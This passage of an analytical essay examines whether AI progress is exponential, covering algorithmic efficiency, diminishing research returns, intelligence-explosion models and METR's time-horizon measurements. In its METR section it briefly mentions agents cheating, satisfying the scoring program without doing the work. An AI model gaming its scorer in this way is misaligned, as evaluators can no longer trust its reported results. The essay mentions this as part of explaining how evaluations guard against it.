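Most of these figures describe pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an earlier study which found that individual improvements at these later stages usually helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Epoch AI estimates that the move to reasoning models was as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. No one outside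 the companies can calculate a yearly trend for these later stages, because the companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for them.

The whole approach is also limited because it counts only training compute. Reasoning models answer better partly because they do more computation for every question, which that count leaves out. Gundlach and colleagues exclude these models for reasons of scope.

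New abilities are harder still to include. When a model first solves a kind of problem that no earlier model could solve, there's no earlier amount of compute to compare it with. Progress can be measured only from that point on, when someone gets the same result with less compute. One could extrapolate how much compute an LSTM would have needed, but that might be more than anyone could ever have used, or the LSTM might never have solved the problem at all. A steady halving time is therefore compatible with either rapid progress or very little progress at the frontier.

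### The case for a faster rate

People who favour the higher estimates argue that the older ones leave out most of what developers now do. Ho gives this as a reason for raising the estimate from threefold a year to about tenfold, and adds that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data and later stages of training can explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent inventions.

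Still, Ho finds the tenfold rate hard to reconcile with the broadly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At that rate, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. A comparison of two other models implies a smaller gain, of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge.

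MIRI's sixtyfold estimate counts anything that helps a later developer reach an old level of capability with less compute, which makes it more complete but much noisier. MIRI fits a line for each capability level and averages the slopes using subjective weights. Lines fitted to so few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

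Some of the gain may also come from compute that the count leaves out. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher. Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. It does suggest that a developer who is catching up can improve faster than one at the frontier, who has no stronger model to learn from.

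## Does each advance take more research effort than the last?

According to Kurzweil's law, each advance makes the next one easier. Many scientists and economists think the opposite happens once a field is past its early years, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. If this is true of AI, chips and algorithms will keep improving at their present pace only while developers keep adding people, experiments and money.

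### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made this kind of argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get that software by understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

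Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. In the central passage, which the economist Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that as scientists study a natural system in more depth, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to extend their theories more often. The brain is an extreme case because evolution and environment have refined every circuit individually, whereas the billions of transistors in a computer's memory are identical. Understanding the brain therefore gets harder as neuroscientists learn more. Kling thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics.

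Allen and Greaves also doubted that breakthroughs arrive on schedule. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe progress in brain science as slow laboratory work interrupted by unpredictable insights. But they didn't think the brake was permanent. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them conceding that the brain is finite and obeys physical laws, so its complexity must eventually run out.

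Kurzweil's reply, *Kurzweil responds* (2011), appeared within days and opens with a complaint that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post from the same month, quotes the substance of both articles. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like Kurzweil's "work until they don't". Kurzweil said this confused a single technology, such as the vacuum tube, with the longer trend. He answered the charge that his law is not a law of physics by arguing that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from individually unpredictable events. No one knows where a given gas molecule will go, but the gas as a whole behaves very predictably.

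The comparison with a gas is a better reply to the objection that breakthroughs are irregular than to the objection that advances get harder to make. Averaging over thousands of projects smooths out luck, but it wouldn't remove a trend that all the projects share, such as rising difficulty.

Kurzweil answered the claim that every circuit in the brain is unique by repeating his argument that the genome is far too small to specify so much detail. He said most of the structure must be repetition, including about a billion similar pattern recognisers in the cortex. He is probably right that the design is compact, but a compact design can still be hard to discover. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi, but someone who saw only a stretch of digits from the middle would struggle to work out the code.

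Allen and Greaves argued that advanced software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", but developers built today's language models without one. Brain research may get harder as it advances, but that didn't slow the approach developers took. The general claim that progress gets harder in any field remains, and if true, it applies to AI research as much as to neuroscience.

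### Is science linear?

The AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the ARC reasoning tests, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science advances roughly linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. In his view, the extra resources only make up for the growing difficulty of research. The number of scientists rose about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, and computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012. Yet he says physics did not get 50 times better between 1940 and 1990, and may have advanced less than in the 50 years before.

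He supports the claim with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact from 0 to 100 and a random effort requirement from 0 to 100. Researchers choose in turn, each picking the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for at most 100 points of effort. Averaged over 100 trials, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

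Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but the numbers don't fit one, since they fall by 61% and then by 21%. The true pattern follows from his set-up. Suppose researchers have so far taken every discovery whose impact is at least m times its cost. When impact and cost are both spread evenly over the same range, the effort spent is proportional to 1/m² and the impact achieved to 1/m, which gives

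total impact ∝ √(total effort)

If the first researcher achieves 801 points, this rule predicts 332 for the second and 255 for the third, close to what he found. The rule holds until the field has yielded about two thirds of its total impact.

If total effort grows exponentially at a rate k, its square root also grows exponentially, at a rate of k/2. Chollet's model therefore produces exponential progress rather than a straight line, with a doubling time twice as long as that of the effort, followed by a slowdown as the field runs out of discoveries. He adds that new fields keep opening up, but he models these in the same way, so the same correction applies to them.

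Chollet's second model, of an AI that improves itself, assumes its result more directly. It assumes that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so even infinitely many discoveries add up to a finite amount of knowledge, and any researcher, human or artificial, must stagnate. Chollet acknowledges that he had no data, and he tells readers to treat the model as something they read "on a random blog".

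That leaves his impression, which many scientists share, that understanding grows linearly. He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the data. They had asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from different decades, and the scientists didn't rate the newer ones clearly higher. But nobody has a unit for understanding, so it's hard to say whether equally important discoveries each add a fixed amount to a field, which would make growth linear, or a fixed percentage, which would make it exponential.

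### How economists measure research productivity

Economists avoid this problem by choosing outputs they can count. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. Spending on laboratories and equipment therefore counts as the number of such workers it could have hired.

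Moore's law is the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The density of transistors kept doubling about every two years, or growing roughly 35% a year. Sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

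Crops and medicine show the same pattern. Bloom and colleagues found that yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept growing at a fairly steady rate while the research behind them expanded much faster. They also found that research productivity for new drugs had fallen by about 3.5% a year since 1970.

Other studies also find that advances take more research effort over time. The philosopher David Thorstad collects several in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a paper that argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He reports that agricultural research spending in developed countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields dropped by 15%. Research productivity, measured as yield growth per dollar spent, therefore fell by almost half. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than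 one in the 2000s. Some of that fall reflects stricter trials, so it probably overstates how much harder drugs have become to discover.

Bloom and colleagues count an advance as a percentage gain, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from one billion to two billion. Measured instead by the number of transistors added, each researcher in 2014 achieved over 100,000 times as much as one in 1971. Each doubling therefore takes more effort than the last even though the effort per additional transistor has fallen sharply. The percentage measure is the relevant one for a dispute about exponential growth.

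Their results for the whole economy are more open to dispute, because economic growth also depends on whether businesses adopt new ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. That could explain weak productivity growth, but transistor density is a physical measurement and doesn't depend on sales in the same way.

### Why output can still grow exponentially

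Turning the definition around gives the model that economists use:

growth rate of knowledge = research productivity × research effort

If productivity falls by 7% a year, effort has to rise by a factor of 1/0.93, or about 7.5%, each year to keep the growth rate constant. The table starts from an output that doubles every two years, as transistor density did. The last column shows what would happen if the number of researchers never changed.

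| Year | Research productivity | Effort | Output with rising effort | Output with flat effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 4.3 | 1,024 | 72 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 18 | 1,048,576 | 670 |

With rising research effort, output growth stays exactly exponential for 40 years, even though each researcher at the end contributes only a twentieth of the percentage gain that one did at the start. Diminishing returns therefore don't by themselves refute exponential progress, but they do make it depend on growing effort.

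The last column assumes that productivity falls because researchers have used up ideas, and not simply because time has passed. In symbols, if A is the level of output,

research productivity = c · A^(−b)

where b measures how quickly the work gets harder. For Moore's law, productivity fell by 7% a year while density grew by 35%, so b is about 0.2. With flat effort, output still rises 670-fold in 40 years, but it follows Ord's equation with an exponent below 1, so the percentage gain shrinks every year.

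If research effort grows at a steady rate s, output eventually grows at a rate of s/b. If the growth of chip research slowed from 7.5% a year to 1%, chip density would eventually grow at about 5% a year. That is still exponential growth, but density would double every 15 years instead of every two, which is far too slow for Kurzweil's dates.

The evidence on chips counts directly against Kurzweil's equations. They set b at zero, so constant expenditure is enough for exponential growth, and growing expenditure is needed only to make it double exponential. The semiconductor industry needed growing expenditure just to sustain exponential growth. He can still argue that the growth feeds itself, since better chips earn the money that pays for more research. This is the kind of feedback he describes, but it depends on customers' budgets, which are limited.

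### What papers and patents count

AI research has expanded. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of 9% a year. AI patents rose from 3,833 in 2010 to 122,511 in 2023, about 30% a year. Both curves look like exponential progress, and people often present them that way.

Paper and patent counts are better evidence of research effort than of progress. Chollet points out that patents mostly reflect how many people work in a field, and that the average scientist writes about as many papers as ever, even if the papers have become narrower. A field that doubled its staff and made half as much progress per person would publish twice as many papers while advancing at the same speed. The growth rates of the two AI counts also differ by a factor of three, so at most one of them could be tracking progress.

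Individual research topics seem to run out of new ideas. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of publications rose, peaked and declined, while the field's total output kept growing. This resembles Kurzweil's picture, in which individual technologies level off while the overall trend continues. But total output measures scientific activity, and it would look much the same if economists learned less from each new topic than from the last.

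### How much does research on AI software return?

To apply the model to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software. The returns to research are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. In the model this equals 1/b. When both quantities grow steadily, there's a simple way to estimate it:

returns = doubling time of effort / doubling time of efficiency

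Chip density doubled every two years while the research behind it doubled about every ten, so its returns were about 5.

For AI software, the answer depends mostly on how effort is measured. Each row below uses the eight-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues found for language models, but with a different measure of effort. The first row uses the publication count, the second uses a hypothetical workforce, and the last two use the growth in spending on computing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

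| Measure of research effort | Doubling time | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 8 years | 12 |
| A workforce that doubles every two years | 2 years | 3 |
| Computing expenditure, growing threefold a year | 7.6 months | 0.95 |
| Computing expenditure, growing fourfold a year | 6 months | 0.75 |

These figures are rough because the periods don't match, much of the computing serves customers rather than research, and the eight-month estimate has wide error margins. But they show why published estimates vary so much. AI research needs both ideas and chips for experiments. An estimate that counts only researchers credits them with progress that the experiments made possible, while one that counts only computing leaves out the researchers' contribution. A fair measure would combine the two, but nobody knows how much weight to give each.

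Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho have estimated returns for narrower kinds of software, including programs for image recognition, learning by trial and error, logic puzzles and industrial planning. Their estimates mostly exceed 1. But two of the data series cover only ten years and four years, and the researchers warn of serious problems with the available methods. For AI software as a whole, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

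### When research supplies its own effort

So far effort has come from outside the model, as companies hire people and buy chips. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so effort rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−b) · A = c · A^(1−b)

The pace of growth now depends on whether returns are above 1 (b below 1) or below 1 (b above 1). If returns are above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds more research capacity than the next doubling requires, so doublings get shorter and growth is hyperbolic. If returns are exactly 1, growth is exponential. If returns are below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades.

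The next table takes eight months for the first doubling and calculates how long ten would take, for a gain of about a thousandfold.

| Returns | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2.2 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 4.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 6.7 years |
| 0.75 | 26% longer | 23 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 680 years |

The difference between 1.2 and 0.75 is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, yet it changes the result from four years to 23. We can't tell from the existing data which side of the threshold AI research is on.

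This also limits how much diminishing returns can prove. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. He grants that AI systems may be better than people at mastering a large body of knowledge, but argues that the fish get scarcer no matter who is fishing. That seems right, but the model already includes this effect, since b is positive in every row of the table, and growth still accelerates when b is less than 1. To rule out an explosion on these grounds, Thorstad would have to show that research gets harder fast enough to prevent one. He himself notes that some models that predict explosive growth assume diminishing research productivity.

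Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks whether favourable returns would last. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, citing how much more Alan Turing achieved in computing than an average person would have. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He makes a similar objection to Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, who calculates AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort applied by AI's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom expects quick gains from, for example, giving a system far more to read. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason why they would continue through many rounds of improvement. The table has the same weakness, because it holds b constant over a thousandfold improvement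 that no one has observed.

He also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, and cites chess and Go ratings among his examples. These ratings are a poor choice because on the Elo scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by about ten. When a rating rises linearly, those odds grow exponentially.

The writer Ramez Naam argued that self-improvement would fade. As Gwern quotes him, if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the square root of 2, about 1.4, which is 70% of 2. But the calculation leaves out that a team with an intelligence of 1 had built an AI with an intelligence of 2. Under the same rule and in the same amount of time,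 that AI could build a 2.8, which could build a 3.4, and so on towards a ceiling of 4. Naam is right that progress fades under his assumption, but each AI is still more intelligent than the one that designed it. The ceiling exists only because each designer starts from scratch with a fixed amount of time, and researchers who improve on the previous design don't face that limit.

More intelligence may not speed up every part of research, and this is the larger gap in all these models. Thorstad, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of a computer program. If nine tenths of the process can run arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow tenth might be waiting for training runs to finish on a fixed stock of chips. Automated researchers could then raise effective effort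 at most tenfold, however efficient their software became. Once effort reached that limit, each doubling would again take longer than the last, even if returns were well above 1.

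## What do measurements of AI capability show?

Faster chips, better algorithms and bigger research budgets matter to Kurzweil's forecast only if they make AI systems more capable. He had no measurements of AI ability when he forecast it, so he relied mainly on the price of computing. Researchers can now measure ability more directly. They find that it has grown very fast on tasks a computer can check, and that this growth has probably sped up since 2024. They don't yet have enough data to draw a growth curve for work that takes judgement.

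### Why test scores flatten

For years, companies measured progress by giving their models standardised exams in subjects such as mathematics and law, according to The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* These exams, or benchmarks, are useful for ranking models, but scores can't exceed 100%, so each benchmark's curve must flatten however quickly the models improve. On most benchmarks, models get close to the maximum score within a year or two.

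The ceiling also distorts the curve long before any model reaches it. Suppose models improve steadily, with the odds of a correct answer rising fivefold every year.

| Year | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 25 | 4% | |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 17% | 13 points |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 33 points |
| 3 | 5 to 1 | 83% | 33 points |
| 4 | 25 to 1 | 96% | 13 points |
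| 5 | 125 to 1 | 99% | 3 points |

Exam scores are usually good enough to rank two models, but they are a poor measure of how much better one is than the other, and the shape of a growth curve depends on the size of that difference. A reader who saw only the first three scores would wrongly conclude that the models' progress was accelerating, and one who saw only the last three would wrongly conclude that it had stalled.

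### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

METR, a nonprofit, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, a scale that has no ceiling. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Philanthropic donors provide most of METR's money, and the AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

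METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The tasks range from looking up a fact to debugging a complicated system, and a program scores the result. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would.

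METR then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them write and run code over many steps. Each agent attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

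ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so

t = 2^(α/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows how gradually success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR first put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two points imply a β of about 0.41, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.5. On this curve, the model would succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

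Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't assume exponential growth, whereas the best-known study of algorithmic progress did.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long an AI can work unattended, though people often read it that way. The tasks also come mostly from software work, so the horizon doesn't show that an AI can do anything a person does in two hours, which is another common misreading. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. On tasks close to its own horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on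 about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to four

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some points on the chart. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, the reasoning model o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025.

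METR published the first edition of the chart in March 2025, using 170 tasks. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

In January 2026 METR released a revised version with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR made new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, so the 228-task trend since 2019 still uses the old estimates for the three earliest models.

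| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth per year, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times are shorter for later starting dates. If growth had been exponential at a steady rate, the doubling times in each column would be roughly the same. The shorter doubling times suggest that the horizon has grown faster than a single exponential since 2019, either because its doubling time keeps shrinking or because it switched once from a slower exponential to a faster one.

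However, the short periods contain few models. The revised trend is based on 11 record-setting models, and the 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones, because the estimate for GPT-4 fell by 35% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This shortens the doubling time over the 29 months between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9. METR thinks the new suite is better, but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

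*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, cited the revision as evidence that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's original estimate. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Developers can increase spending on one kind of training very quickly only while it is a small part of the budget.

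### When the hard tasks run out

METR designed its chart to avoid the ceiling on ordinary benchmarks, but the chart reached a similar limit about a year after it appeared. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

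On a trend that doubles every 131 days, going from 5 hours to 66 takes about 16 months. The 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leading model, released two months earlier, and many people took this as a sign that AI was accelerating. Lee argues that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artefact.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR staff member earlier that year, had predicted that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026. Agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, that would have taken people weeks or months.

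Long tasks are expensive to add because METR has to pay people to do them. Four attempts at a 16-hour task take 64 hours of professional time, even if every attempt succeeds. In the January revision, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's tests of public models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. For the longest tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long a person would need.

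### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses benchmarks of varying difficulty, so when models score near the maximum on one, harder ones can still distinguish between them.

Epoch AI puts the results on one scale with item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. A common version, which Epoch AI uses for a similar index of mathematical ability, is

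chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a model's ability equals the question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. A question that every model answers correctly provides almost no evidence about which one is best, so it has little influence on their relative scores. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one make it possible to link the two tests, much as Nordhaus linked several tests to compare mechanical calculators with modern processors.

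The scale has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but the 20-point difference doesn't correspond to a number of hours or a share of any job. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the drawback of combining so many tests, since METR's chart covers fewer skills but has units anyone can understand.

According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, slightly faster than the steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version.

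A straight line on the ECI is compatible with METR's exponential. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year,

14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year

which is one doubling every 130 days, almost exactly what METR measured for models since 2023. This is weak confirmation, because the rule was worked out from the models that METR had tested. But it means that someone who calls recent progress linear and someone who calls it exponential may be describing the same models on different scales.

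### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures to test whether progress had sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code under tight restrictions.

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third allowed a line to bend once, wherever that best fit the data. The other five were smooth curves that keep getting steeper, from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola.

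A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the data up to some date, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. The broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, including counting only record-setting models and counting only the main releases from three large companies.

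On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI had put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so the two lines there mean that a faster exponential trend replaced a slower one.

This only partly fits Kurzweil's picture. Progress did accelerate, but in his formula the doubling time shrinks smoothly, while a single sudden change in pace fits these data best. Nordhaus's record of computing costs also showed sudden changes of pace. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two-line model, so the data don't rule out continuing acceleration. The two-line model also had an advantage, because Epoch AI already knew when reasoning models had appeared and could sort the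 data accordingly.

Reasoning models may not be the whole cause, because developers also began to use more computation for each answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. *Think Fast* (2026) provides some evidence that written reasoning matters. It measured time horizons for models that must answer without written reasoning, and found that they also grew exponentially but took about a year to double. Adding longer tasks with several steps shortened the estimated doubling time to 319 days (interval 155 to 612). That is two to three times METR's 131 days, about the ratio that Epoch AI found. The two studies used different tasks, so the match may be partly luck.

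Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. A single straight line fitted its results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other measures comes from training for particular kinds of work and may not carry over to other kinds. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

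### What if the human times are wrong?

METR's scale depends on human timings, many of which are rough. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid timing from people who attempted them, usually because too few succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR also thinks its times overstate how long an experienced employee would take, because the people it hires start each task without background knowledge, as a new hire or freelance contractor would.

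METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) tested how much this matters. The reanalysis allowed for errors in the timings and carried them through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

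The logarithmic axis explains why the doubling time is so much steadier. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, then every horizon is too, and

ln(c · x) = ln c + ln x

The whole line moves up by ln c, and its slope stays the same. A 2.3-fold error therefore shifts the date when a model reaches a given horizon by about five months but doesn't change the rate of growth.

The slope changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler names one such bias that the public data can't test, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people. Suppose this made a task that is really ten times longer appear only eight times longer. Each recorded doubling would then stand for more than a doubling, and the true doubling time would be

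131 × log₁₀(8) ≈ 118 days

In that case METR's chart would understate the pace of progress. If people's times on hard tasks were inflated instead, it would overstate it.

The time a task takes a human also may not measure its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the human time. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but a doubling of the horizon meant less between 2 and 30 minutes than elsewhere.

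Correcting for difficulty makes the recent acceleration look larger. Most of the growth from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes fell in the easy range, yet it took 21 months, or 6.3 months per doubling. The growth from o1 to GPT-5's 3 hours was harder but took only eight months, or 3.7 months per doubling.

### Work that a computer can't check

The more serious limit is the kind of work these measures cover. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers. Developers have focused on these subjects, partly because reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to score. Progress may have accelerated less in other kinds of work.

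METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. *Think Fast* found doubling times from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject, though some of its categories include only a few benchmarks.

Agents also do worse when the work is messier. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of only checking whether it passes automatic tests. Naam estimates that, in real work, OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. If that gap stayed constant, agents' performance on real work would follow the same exponential curve as the benchmark, about 22 months behind. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that agents are improving more slowly on real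 work than on the benchmark.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

But a count of useful evaluations can hide progress when the count is near zero, just as a test score hides it near 100%. METR rated the best designs of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". That is an improvement, but two verbal ratings can't show whether it was linear or exponential. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

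## Could the same measurements fit another growth curve?

An exponential fits METR's time horizons well, but other curves may fit them too. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argue that an S-curve fits them, and that the curve has already begun to flatten. Other critics argue that nobody can say what shape AI progress has, because capability has no scale with equal units.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

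Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR counted as record-setting, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the models' 50% time horizons:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ · date + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steeply the curve rises and δ₂ sets when it rises. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a logistic curve, but its fit put the inflection point far in the future.

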